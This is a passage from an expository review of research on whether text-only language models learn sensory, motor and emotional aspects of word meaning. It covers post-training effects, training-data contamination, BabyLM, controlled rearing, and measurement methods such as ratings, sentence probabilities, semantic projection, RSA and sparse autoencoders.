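Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π*<sub>RL</sub> is the probability that the model now gives the answer, and *π*<sub>SFT</sub> is the probability that it gave the answer after supervised fine-tuning. *β* sets the strength of the penalty for changing that probability. If training raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, so the penalty takes 1.39*β* points off the score whenever the model gives that answer. This penalty is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

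The formula gives Xu and colleagues less support than they suggest. It measures distance from the model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the pre-trained model, so it doesn't limit how much the contractors' example answers could change the model. It also only penalizes change, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewards the model for still predicting its original training text well, which helps Xu and colleagues' case somewhat. Even with these restraints, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so the model's behaviour had clearly changed a great deal.

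Post-training very likely also affected the model's answers to the questions Xu and colleagues were studying. When they asked how strongly it experienced a word through the senses or through movement, the model kept replying that it had no biological body, so they had to ask how strongly "human beings" experience the word instead. A base model, which only continues text, would be unlikely to reply this way.

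The GPT-4 report contains better evidence for their position. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exams before and after post-training, and the two versions did equally well on average. This suggests that most of the model's factual knowledge came from pre-training. But post-training made the model's confidence less reliable. Before post-training, answers the model gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Afterwards, its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. Rating the smell of a rose from 0 to 5 also requires a graded judgement, so it may be closer to stating a degree of confidence than to picking the right answer on a chemistry exam.

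Post-training probably taught these models few new facts about roses. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests to InstructGPT, and probably few of them concerned smells. But post-training could have changed how the models use a rating scale, and the penalty doesn't rule this out. Researchers could test this by asking the base and post-trained versions of one open model the same questions, a comparison that Lin (2025) recommends to psychologists generally in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*. DeepSeek-V3 can't serve as the base model in Xu and colleagues' study, because the version they tested had also been post-trained.

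### Colours and places written as numbers

Even text can contain something close to a measurement. Web pages specify colours by codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen should produce, each from 0 to 255. Common colour tables list crimson as (220, 20, 60), scarlet as (255, 36, 0) and orange as (255, 165, 0). Treating these as points in space, the distance from scarlet to crimson is

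√(35² + 16² + 60²) ≈ 71,

and the distance from scarlet to orange is 129. A learner that has read the table can therefore work out that scarlet is nearer to crimson, without any help from novels or descriptions of lipstick.

Geographical coordinates do the same for places. A model that knows Lyon is south of Paris may have learned this from travel writing or from the two cities' latitudes. Code for drawing pictures, which gives the position and size of every circle and line, is a third source. None of this is rare in modern training data. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17% of the training data for Meta's Llama 3 was computer code.

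Strictly speaking, a model that learned from colour codes has still learned only from text. But its success would show that written records can teach a learner about colour, not that ordinary talk about strawberries and sunsets can. This matters when comparing the model with blind people, since few people learn what scarlet is like from a table of colour codes.

### Norms and test questions in the training data

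Psychologists publish norms, which are people's average ratings of thousands of words. Both sets that Xu and colleagues used were available online before GPT-4's training data ended. One set rates about 40,000 words for smell, taste, touch and so on. If a model's training text included those ratings, the model might repeat them instead of working them out from descriptions of the things the words refer to.

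Developers do not always know what is in their own data. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions for language models, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training text, so it left the test out of its results. It had also deliberately included some training problems from a mathematics test. Outsiders can't check for test material in a corpus that isn't public, and Wilcox and colleagues point out that the corpora behind large models may well contain textbooks and articles on cognitive science, including the key examples that researchers use as tests.

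Lin cites work by Trott in which GPT-4's ratings of words agreed with people's at least as well as individual people agreed with one another. It is unclear how much of this agreement depends on the human ratings having been published before GPT-4 was trained. Xu and colleagues checked their models against other sets of human ratings, but those had also been public for years, so the check is better evidence that the models are consistent than that they hadn't seen the ratings in training. However, their models matched people poorly on the published ratings of bodily movement, which is not what one would expect if they had memorised the ratings.

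To check whether a model has memorised published ratings, researchers can collect ratings for words or scenes that no earlier study covered, and test the model before publishing them. If it does equally well on the new items and the old ones, memorisation probably doesn't explain its performance.

### Why Li and colleagues used RoBERTa

These problems explain why Li and colleagues, writing in 2023, picked RoBERTa, which was already several years old. It was open, had not been trained on user feedback, and was good enough to recognise emotions in text. Because it had no post-training at all, the question of how much a penalty restrained it does not arise.

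Li and colleagues did use human judgements to get answers out of RoBERTa. They trained a separate prompt for each emotion on Reddit comments that people had labelled. They kept the model's weights fixed, so the labels could not change what RoBERTa had learned, but the labels helped determine which parts of its knowledge the prompts drew on. They also caution that models trained in other ways might not give equally strong evidence.

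Many of today's leading models are far more capable than RoBERTa but less suitable for this research. Their developers commonly train them on images as well as text, offer only post-trained versions and keep the training data secret. Researchers can still test what such a model has learned, but they can't say with any confidence where that knowledge came from.

Web text now includes writing by AI assistants, which often states obvious facts that people seldom mention. Hauptman and colleagues' example of an explicit description was a GPT-4 sentence explaining that Skittles are small, round sweets in bright colours. As such sentences accumulate online, a base model trained on recent web pages will have an easier task than RoBERTa had, and will also pick up some of the effects of other models' post-training.

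### How much the models read

A model trained only on text may still have had far more of it than any person could read. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Children with little language around them may hear a tenth of that. A keen reader adds perhaps 10 million words a year, so a 20-year-old might have reached 400 million. Wilcox and colleagues estimate that a typical American child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence.

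Xu and colleagues equate the training text of GPT-3 with 20,000 years of human reading. At a keen reader's 10 million words a year, this amounts to

20,000 × 10 million = 200 billion words.

Frank's figure for GPT-3 is higher, at 500 billion tokens. Tokens are the units a model divides text into, including punctuation and parts of words. By the usual rule of thumb, a token is three-quarters of an English word, which makes the total 375 billion words, or 37,500 years of reading.

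Wilcox and colleagues report that Llama 3, whose weights Meta has released, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The same rule converts this to about 11 trillion words, or 1.1 million years of reading. The total is still more than 900,000 years without the computer code.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little language | 6 million | 0.06 |
| Five-year-old who hears a great deal | 60 million | 0.6 |
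| Well-read 20-year-old | up to 400 million | 4 |
| GPT-3 | about 200 billion | 2,000 |
| Llama 3 | about 11 trillion | 110,000 |

Training a model on a million years' worth of reading is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about people, though not to the claim that some learner can extract knowledge about colour from text. Wilcox and colleagues add that, besides matching the total amount of text, a model should see no more examples of the particular thing it has to learn than people typically do. A hundred million words of recipes, for example, would give a model far more examples of the colours of fruit than people typically encounter.

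Frank considers several reasons why children need so much less language. They may be born with some knowledge of objects and people, they learn from adults who respond to them, and the tests we give them tend to be easier. They also see, touch and taste what people are talking about. If that last reason explains much of the difference, the quantity of text may be making up for the missing senses. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar when they call this kind of learning possible but inefficient. Nobody has yet separated the explanations well enough to say how large a part the senses play.

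### Models with a child's share of text

The most direct response is to train models on less text. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, research teams compete to build the best language model from no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), the standard collection combines transcripts of adults talking to children with children's books, subtitles and sources such as Wikipedia. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that recent rules let a model go through the text up to ten times, so a model trained on 100 million words can process up to a billion, counting repeats.

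Wilcox and colleagues, who helped organise the first round, report that some of the best models came within a few percentage points of people at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. So a learner can pick up much of English grammar from roughly the amount of language a child gets. They add that the winning methods often do not resemble how a child learns and that every model in that round learned English.

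The fourth round, in 2026, began to address the last point by adding a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese, which Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tests for the two standard categories. In several, a model chooses between sentences. BLiMP, for example, contains pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Other tests cover reading comprehension, how well the model predicts people's reading times, and whether it learns words in roughly the order children do.

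A few of the tests concern knowledge of the world. According to *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (2025), EWoK covers physical concepts and causes, while COMPS tests whether a model passes properties down from a general category to its members. An item in the style of EWoK might pair "the glass fell on stone" and "the glass fell on a pillow" with "it broke" and "it stayed whole". The model has to match each outcome to its cause, so preferring the more common sentence doesn't help. The 2026 round also included a test of physical common sense that the organisers kept hidden until shortly before the deadline.

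BabyLM nonetheless mainly tests grammar and general language skills. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes it as a competition to do well on tests of syntax. *Squeezing More from Limited Data* treats the EWoK scores as supplementary because they seem noisier, and *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) points out that the usual tests leave out how people work out which object a speaker means. None of the official tests covers how strongly people smell a rose or which muscles they use to kick a ball. The models' success at grammar therefore doesn't show how much a child-sized amount of text teaches about the senses.

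Researchers could test the existing models on such questions, but probably not by asking the models directly. Frank notes that models trained on about as much text as a person encounters produce incoherent continuations at best, and can't pick up a new task from instructions or examples. Researchers would have to infer what the models have learned from the probabilities they assign to sentences, or from their internal activations.

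Frank describes TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a large language model, from which small models learn surprisingly well. But the large model had already been trained on billions of words, and its stories pass on a condensed version of that text. Training a small model on them therefore doesn't show how much can be learned from a small amount of language alone.

### Controlled rearing

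Training small models from scratch also lets researchers choose what text they are trained on. To test whether an animal needs some experience, such as seeing its mother, biologists sometimes raise it without that experience. Some language researchers have borrowed the biologists' term, controlled rearing, for training a model on text with chosen evidence removed.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested this with phrases like "a beautiful five days". The phrase is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and "days" is plural. "A five days" sounds wrong, but adding the adjective makes it acceptable. The pattern is also rare, so a model that accepts it might just have memorised examples from its training data.

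The researchers first trained models on about as much language as a person encounters, and confirmed that these models learned the pattern in phrases like "a beautiful five days". They then deleted the sentences that contained the pattern and trained new models on the remaining text. The new models still assigned the pattern a higher probability than scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days", so they must have learned it from something else in the text.

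Misra and Mahowald deleted other kinds of phrases and trained the models again to see which ones had helped them learn the rare pattern. The models learned it less well without related phrases such as "a few days", which also put "a" before a plural noun. They seem to have learned the rare pattern partly from these more common phrases. Testing only a finished model could have shown that it had learned the pattern, but not from which sentences.

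The same method can be used to study concepts. A researcher could delete every sentence that mentions both strawberries and red, train a new model, and see whether it still groups strawberries with fire engines. If it did, indirect clues such as jam stains and sunburn would have been enough for it to learn the connection. Colour codes and published norms both threaten the text-only approach, and removing them would show how much a model relies on them. Researchers have already altered training text in this way to study how models learn about colour.

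It is harder, though, to delete all the evidence for a fact than for a phrase. "A beautiful five days" has a fixed form that a program can search for, whereas a writer can convey that strawberries are red by comparing them to lips or rubies. Any deletion also leaves less text to learn from, so a fair comparison needs a second model trained with the same number of sentences removed at random. Each new question means training more models, which is practical with 100 million words but hardly so with 11 trillion. For now, researchers can usually control a model's training text only if the model is small, and small models may miss connections that a larger one would learn from the same text.

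## How a model's knowledge is measured, and how the measure changes the answer

Researchers can't directly see what a model has learned, even when they know exactly what it has read. They can only observe the words it writes, the probabilities it gives to words, and the activations of its artificial neurons. From people, they have ratings, lists of words and reaction times. To compare a model with people, researchers need a linking hypothesis, which is an assumption that some number taken from the model corresponds to some measurement of human behaviour.

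Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, divide the comparison of a model with people into three steps. Researchers adapt a task so that a model can do it, choose a linking hypothesis about how the model's numbers relate to people's, and calculate how well the two fit. Shah and Varma warn that the linked quantities are often very different. For example, many studies use the probability a model gives to a word to predict how many milliseconds people spend reading it. A good fit between such different quantities leaves it unclear what the model has explained. A poor fit is also ambiguous, because either the model lacks the knowledge or the linking hypothesis is wrong.

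The usual measure of fit is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation first replaces each number with its place in the order, so it measures only how similarly the two sets rank the items. Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because averages of human answers contain some noise. Researchers therefore estimate a human ceiling, which is roughly how well the averages from one group of people predict the averages from another.

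### Asking for ratings

The simplest method is to give the model a question and a scale, and record the number it writes. Xu and colleagues gave their models nearly the same instructions human raters had read, followed by a list of words, and averaged the answers over four runs. Researchers who use this method assume that the model's number reflects what it has learned about the word, much as a person's rating reflects what that person knows.

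The result can depend on which human ratings the researcher uses. When Xu and colleagues checked their models against a second set of norms, most correlations changed only moderately, but Gemini's correlation with human ratings of how arousing words are fell from 0.66 to 0.15, and PaLM's correlation with ratings of how pleasant they are fell from 0.78 to 0.44. In one case GPT-4 did better on the second set, with a correlation of 0.88 for ratings of grasping, compared with 0.66 for ratings of hand and arm movement in the first. The two sets of human arousal ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.6, so differences between the norms probably explain some of Gemini's drop, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

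### "You" and "human beings"

The wording of the question also matters. Human raters had reported how strongly they themselves experience a thing. Xu and colleagues' models responded that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked them how strongly "human beings" experience it.

Asking about people in general, rather than about the respondent, changes what the answer measures. A woman born without a sense of smell should answer 0 when asked how strongly she experiences roses by smelling. When asked how strongly human beings do, she can answer 5, because she has heard people talk about the scent of roses all her life. Her second answer is correct, but it reflects what she knows about other people and gives us no reason to think she has ever experienced the scent herself.

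Xu and colleagues reply that a model still has to use its internal representations to answer. Those representations come from text that people wrote, so in their view the answers reflect the concepts people share. This is true, but a model would also use its internal representations to answer a question about tax law. A good answer to the reworded question shows that the model has learned from text that roses smell strongly to people, which is enough to prove that text can teach this part of the concept of a rose. It doesn't show whether the model uses this fact when nobody mentions smell, for example when it recommends flowers for a hospital ward.

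The new wording also makes one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons uneven. They tested whether a model agrees with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. But each person reported their own experience, while the model estimated what people in general experience. An estimate of the average will often match a stranger's answer better than one person's unusual experience does. Researchers could make the comparison fair by asking a new group of people the reworded question, ideally including some who lack the relevant sense.

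Some rating tasks don't need this change. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models how far they agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." The people in the original study had rated the same statements, which can be rated without reporting a smell or a movement.

### Comparing the probabilities of sentences

A researcher can avoid asking questions altogether by giving the model a sentence and reading off the probability it assigns to some part of it. This suits base models, which may not answer a question but always assign probabilities. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, used the quantity

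log *p*("bird" | "A robin is a"),

the logarithm of the probability that "bird" comes next. If a model gave "bird" a probability of 0.2 after "A robin is a" and 0.05 after "A penguin is a" (both invented), the natural logarithms would be about −1.6 and −3.0. The linking hypothesis is that a more probable sentence is one the model treats as more plausible, which Misra and colleagues call a simplifying assumption.

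The researchers always measured the probability of the category word and changed only the animal before it. A score for the whole sentence would partly reflect how often people write about robins, and it would also depend on how the model splits up words. RoBERTa divides "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and because "ich" is almost certain to follow "ostr", the sentence would get a misleadingly high probability.

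A sentence can be improbable for many reasons. "She squeezed the lemon with pliers" describes an odd but possible event, and "She squeezed the lemon with a rainbow" describes an impossible one, but a model may reasonably assign both a low probability because neither is likely to appear in print. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), which tested 35 base models, concluded that their predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. A low probability is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned that something can't happen.

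### Typicality, and a conclusion that came too early

People consider some members of a category better examples of it than others. Robins are more typical birds than penguins, and chairs are more typical furniture than clocks. People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and more likely to generalize a new fact about robins to all birds. Researchers have tested several times whether text-only models learn these differences in typicality, and the results have depended heavily on the measure.

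Misra and colleagues compared their sentence probabilities with ratings that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1975 for 565 items. They used ratings because little of the original reaction-time data was available. Across models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the rank correlations were between 0.24 and 0.41. The models favoured typical items but distinguished them from atypical ones less sharply than people did.

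In a second test, Misra and colleagues used invented words. They gave the model the sentence "Robins can dax" and measured the probability it then assigned to "All birds can dax". A model that reasons as people do should assign the conclusion a higher probability after robins than after penguins. But models also tend to repeat a phrase they have just seen, whatever the category. This tendency and the effect of the first sentence's word order together accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. After correcting for both, the researchers again found only modest agreement with people. They took the results to suggest that text alone was "insufficient to acquire typicality knowledge", though elsewhere in the paper they limited this claim to the models of the time.

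The study's own results gave reasons for caution. In every family of models but one, larger models generally matched people better, so the models might have been limited by their size rather than by learning only from text. A simple program that only counted sequences of up to five words did about as well as some of the smaller models, which suggests the measure was partly picking up common phrases.

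The same researchers soon changed the measure, explaining that they wanted to avoid the superficial influences on sentence probabilities seen in the earlier work. In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to label sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false, then tested them on properties absent from this extra training. The models scored 0.78 to 0.79 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed truths and false alarms. Labelling every sentence true would have scored about 0.66. When the researchers then taught a model that one animal "can dax", it extended this more readily to animals of the same kind than to others. This tested categories rather than typicality, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it gave a much more favourable picture of what text had taught models of the same generation.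 However, the models had now also trained on thousands of true and false sentences based on what people had said about things.

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) returned to comparing sentence probabilities, this time in Italian. It tested whether models favour the example of a category that people think of most readily over the one they think of least readily. The models did well compared with those in earlier studies, but they did worse in categories for which people could name many examples.

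*The One-Word Census* (2026) used a different measure, asking 105 models for a single example of each category. For trees, 95% of the models answered "oak", but only 31% of the people in a published set of norms gave it first. For fruit, 14% of people named orange first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange. By this measure, models appear to favor the typical example far more than people do, whereas in Misra and colleagues' test they appeared to favor it less. One likely reason is that a model that rates oak only slightly more typical than maple may still answer "oak" nearly every time. The comparison is also loose, because the norms come from American undergraduates of around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

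Future tests of typicality will also have to deal with contamination. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) put the ratings from three classic studies online, so later models may have been trained on them.

### Distances between word vectors

A third approach uses the vectors inside a model. The researcher takes the vectors for two words, **a** and **b**, and calculates their cosine:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

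The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adds the results. The bars stand for a vector's length. The linking hypothesis is that people find two things more similar when their vectors point in more similar directions. Some researchers extend this hypothesis to reaction times. Shah and Varma describe work in which the similarity of a model's vectors for two numbers predicts how long people take to say which number is larger.

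A cosine gives only one overall similarity, while people can compare the same two things in many ways. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, give the example of dolphins and alligators, which are fairly similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are. Their solution was to draw a line through the space of word vectors from "small" to "large", and see where each animal falls along it. In practice they averaged several words at each end:

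**d** = average of (**large**, **big**, **huge**) − average of (**small**, **little**, **tiny**)

size of *w* = (**w** · **d**) / |**d**|

Here **w** is the vector for a word *w*, such as "horse", and **d** is the direction in which size increases. Dividing by the length of **d** only changes the units. The linking hypothesis is that a word's position on the line corresponds to where people would place the thing it names on a mental scale of size.

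The subtraction is essential, as a small example with invented vectors shows. Suppose that "small" is (4, 1), "large" is (4, 3), "mouse" is (5, 1) and "horse" is (2, 3). Then **d** is (0, 2), which has length 2, and

mouse: (5 × 0 + 1 × 2) / 2 = 1

horse: (2 × 0 + 3 × 2) / 2 = 3

The horse correctly comes out larger. But if we project the animals onto "large" alone, which has length 5, the mouse scores 23 / 5 = 4.6 and the horse only 17 / 5 = 3.4. The words "small" and "large" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors share a large component, which in this example is the first coordinate, 4. This shared component doesn't help us tell small things from large ones, and subtracting one vector from the other removes it.

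Grand and colleagues tried this on 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger and cities by cost. They mainly used GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur near each other in text. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. When they used only one end of each scale, the median dropped to 0.06. Both methods used the same vectors, so someone who had tried only the second might have concluded that word statistics contain almost no such knowledge.

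The results varied widely between combinations. First names by gender reached 0.94, while cities by cost scored −0.15. Disagreement among the human raters explains only a little of this variation. The failure on cities might mean that the vectors contain little information about what cities cost, or that the adjectives Grand and colleagues chose made a poor scale for cities. A bad result with this method always leaves both possibilities open, because the researcher must choose the two ends of the scale.

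### Representational similarity analysis by hand

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by whether they treat the same pairs of items as similar. Xu and colleagues explain that it can find similarities that a comparison of one rating scale at a time would miss. For example, pasta and roses may both get high ratings for smell, but people consider pasta much more like noodles because of how it looks and tastes.

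Suppose a person and a model rate the three words from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience each thing through smell, taste and sight. The ratings here are invented.

| | Person: smell, taste, sight | Model: smell, taste, sight |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Noodles | 3, 4, 3 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Roses | 5, 1, 4 | 5, 1, 5 |

The first step is to calculate the distance between each pair of words, separately for the person and the model. Xu and colleagues used Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. For the person, pasta and noodles differ by 1 on smell, 1 on taste and 0 on sight, so the distance is

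√(1² + 1² + 0²) ≈ 1.41.

The other distances follow in the same way. The next step is to rank them from smallest to largest.

| Pair | Person's distance | Rank | Model's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.41 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Noodles and roses | 3.74 | 2 | 4.69 | 3 |
| Pasta and roses | 4.24 | 3 | 3.74 | 2 |

The last step is to correlate the two sets of ranks. When there are no ties, Spearman's formula is

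*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*D*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of pairs and *D* is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. The differences here are 0, 1 and 1, so

*ρ* = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5.

The person and the model agree that pasta and noodles are the closest pair, but disagree about which of the two is further from roses. With only three pairs, the score can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Xu and colleagues required at least 50 shared words, which gives at least 1,225 pairs. Before calculating the distances, they put the ratings on a common scale so that a dimension with widely spread ratings would not dominate.

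RSA keeps only the pattern of distances. A second model that copied the person's ratings but swapped smell and taste throughout would rate roses as having a strong taste and hardly any smell. The swap leaves every distance unchanged, so this model would still score a perfect 1. A model that reversed every rating, giving 5 where the person gave 0, would also score 1. Because the last step uses only ranks, RSA also ignores whether roses are slightly or enormously further from pasta than noodles are.

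The method therefore works best alongside a comparison of the individual scales, which Xu and colleagues also made. It needs only a table of distances from each system, though, so it can compare systems that have no scales in common. Li and colleagues used it to match single artificial neurons to human judgements of emotions.

RSA also inherits the assumptions behind whatever numbers go into it. If the ratings measure knowledge about people, so do the distances between them.

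### One model, three tasks

Different measures would matter less if they all gave the same answer. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether they do, using 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. They compared three tasks:

- listing the features of each thing, and then judging which features apply to which things;
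- choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third;
- rating the similarity of two things from 1 to 7.

The researchers calculated a map from each task, with similar things close together. They then measured the percentage of the variation in distances on one map that another map could account for.

People's maps agreed well across the three measures. Agreement was 96% between feature lists and choices among three words, 84% between feature lists and similarity ratings, and 72% between choices and ratings. This is more impressive because the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, while the other two sets came from Americans many years later.

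GPT-3's maps agreed less well with each other. Its feature lists and choices shared 72% of their variation, but its similarity ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either. How closely GPT-3 appeared to match people also depended on the task, so two researchers using different tasks could have reached opposite conclusions about it. Its feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in people's similarity ratings, while its similarity ratings accounted for only 51%.

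Suresh and colleagues suggested that people use a stable core of knowledge about each concept in every task, whereas GPT-3 may have no such core because it computes a word's vector from the surrounding text. This explanation is possible, but their experiment can't establish it. GPT-3 might have had stable knowledge of tools and reptiles but been bad at using a seven-point scale. The items also fell into two very different groups, so much of the agreement in people's maps may have come from the easy distinction between tools and reptiles. The results are now mainly of historical interest as a description of language models, but they still show the risk of relying on one task.

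GPT-3's original feature lists contained 786 pairs of a thing and a feature. When Suresh and colleagues then asked it whether each feature applied to each thing, it answered yes for 7,845 pairs, about ten times as many as it had listed.

### Producing words freely

In a much larger study from May 2026, Chlapanis and colleagues compared mentioning with agreeing in more recent models. They repeated an experiment in which people read abstract nouns such as "justice" and wrote down four properties or situations that came to mind. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy".

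Each of 21 models did this ten times for 293 nouns. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: things people sense or do, inner states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations. The researchers calculated the proportion of each noun's answers that fell into each category, for people and for each tested model. For each category, they correlated the human and model proportions across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

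The linking hypothesis is that the kinds of words a model produces for a concept show what the concept consists of for that model, as people's answers are supposed to show for people. The models did badly on this measure, but much better when the same researchers asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality.

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Human ceiling |
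|---|---|---|
| Free production, 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Free production, 235 other abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Free production, 119 concrete words | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Ratings, 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The two tasks used different sets of nouns, so Chlapanis and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 93 nouns and three categories that the tasks shared. On average, models reached 78% of the human ceiling in ratings and 32% in free production. With RSA instead of ordinary correlations, the averages were 0.49 for ratings and 0.10 for free production.

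For the first set of nouns, 32.5% of people's answers were about emotions and other inner states, compared with 13.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verbal associations made up 45 to 48% of these models' answers and 26% of people's. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

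Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. The people in the first experiment were German speakers, while the models worked from English translations. The ceiling of 0.97 is therefore an estimate of how well a second group of German speakers would have done, with the same team sorting the answers. English speakers would probably have scored somewhat lower. Sorting the answers also takes judgement, and two of the researchers agreed on only 69% of them. But when they replaced the sorting model's decisions with their own for three leading models, the correlations hardly changed. A second experiment, with different words and categories, produced almost the same gap.

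The wording of the prompt had a modest effect. Telling the three leading models to recall moments when they had personally experienced "justice" made all of their answers less like people's, with Gemini falling from 0.26 to 0.16. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude from 0.27 to 0.34 and Gemini from 0.26 to 0.30, but left GPT-5.4 almost unchanged. Asking for twelve properties instead of four did not close the gap either.

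The ceiling of 0.38 applies only to post-trained models, and two base models exceeded it. With the same prompt, the base version of Gemma 3 4B reached 0.41 against 0.37 for the assistant version, and the base version of Qwen3 8B reached 0.45 against 0.36. The base models also produced more words about inner states, though still too many verbal associations. Post-training therefore seems to account for part of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the base models needed three worked examples to do the task at all, and the choice of examples shifted their answers. It is still the most relevant result here, since the question is what text alone can teach.

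Chlapanis and colleagues call the difference a "grounding gap" and suggest that more text alone may not close it. Their results show clearly that current assistants' associations differ from people's. The results are much weaker evidence that the models failed to learn about emotions from text, because the same models can identify emotional nouns when asked.

People also leave out a lot of what they know when they list features. Misra and colleagues noticed in 2022 that, in a well-known collection of such lists, people had given "has a mouth" for only 6 of 152 animals. This doesn't mean they thought the other 146 had no mouths. Earlier studies had treated unlisted features as false, so they may have marked models' correct answers as wrong.

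### Features inside the model

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for this knowledge inside two post-trained Gemma 3 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that describe a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as food or family, which a single artificial neuron often does not.

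The researchers first collected 425 nouns with extreme human ratings on dimensions such as how social or emotional they are. For each noun, they had another model write ten sentences ending in it, deleted the noun, and recorded which features were active just before the gap. Any feature that responded to at least five nouns from one category became a candidate. They then gave the models prompts asking for properties of the nouns in the rating task, and correlated each candidate's activation with people's ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature reached a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8. Picking the best of many candidates inflates these figures somewhat, but chance is unlikely to produce correlations that high across hundreds of nouns.

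In some cases a feature matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. When Gemma 3 4B rated words on the sensory scales, its ratings had an average correlation of −0.09 with people's. But one of its features, which responded to edible food, had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings on a sensory dimension. The model seems to have picked up information about taste that it couldn't express on a seven-point scale.

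A feature that tracks people's ratings may still have no effect on what the model writes. To test this, the researchers kept individual features highly active while Gemma 3 4B produced properties. A social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points, and an emotional feature raised the share of answers about inner states by 9.4 points, so the features can influence the output. But many features fit their matched dimension only loosely. One associated with bodily movement responded to forceful or momentous events in general, which might include an election as well as a kick.

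## Emotional, sensory and motor features: what models recover

A learner that has only text to learn from may pick up some parts of a concept more easily than others. Writers often say that a smell was lovely or a journey frightening, but they rarely say which muscles a person uses to open a jar. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing four models with thousands of people on 18 kinds of word rating.

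### Eighteen ratings

The human ratings came from two published sets of norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words. Xu and colleagues used seven of the scales:

- valence, or how good or bad a thing is;
- arousal, or how exciting or calming it is;
- dominance, or how much in control the word makes a person feel;
- size;
- association with men or women;
- concreteness;
- imageability, or how easy the thing is to imagine.

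The label "non-sensorimotor" means only that the questions for these scales do not name a sense or a body part. Excitement may still involve the body, and imageability is partly about mental pictures.

The other 11 scales came from the Lancaster Norms, for which 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words from 0 to 5. Six scales measure how strongly people experience a thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (sensations inside the body). Five measure how strongly they experience it through actions of the foot and leg, hand and arm, mouth and throat, torso, and head. The two sets of norms share 4,442 words, and the models rated these on all 18 scales.

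All four models matched people's average ratings significantly better on the non-sensorimotor scales than on the sensorimotor ones. They did particularly well on valence, where the correlation with people's ratings was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. On arousal, both had a correlation of 0.64.

People disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues also compared how well each run of a model agreed with each person to how well pairs of people agreed about the words both had rated. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

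| Model | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
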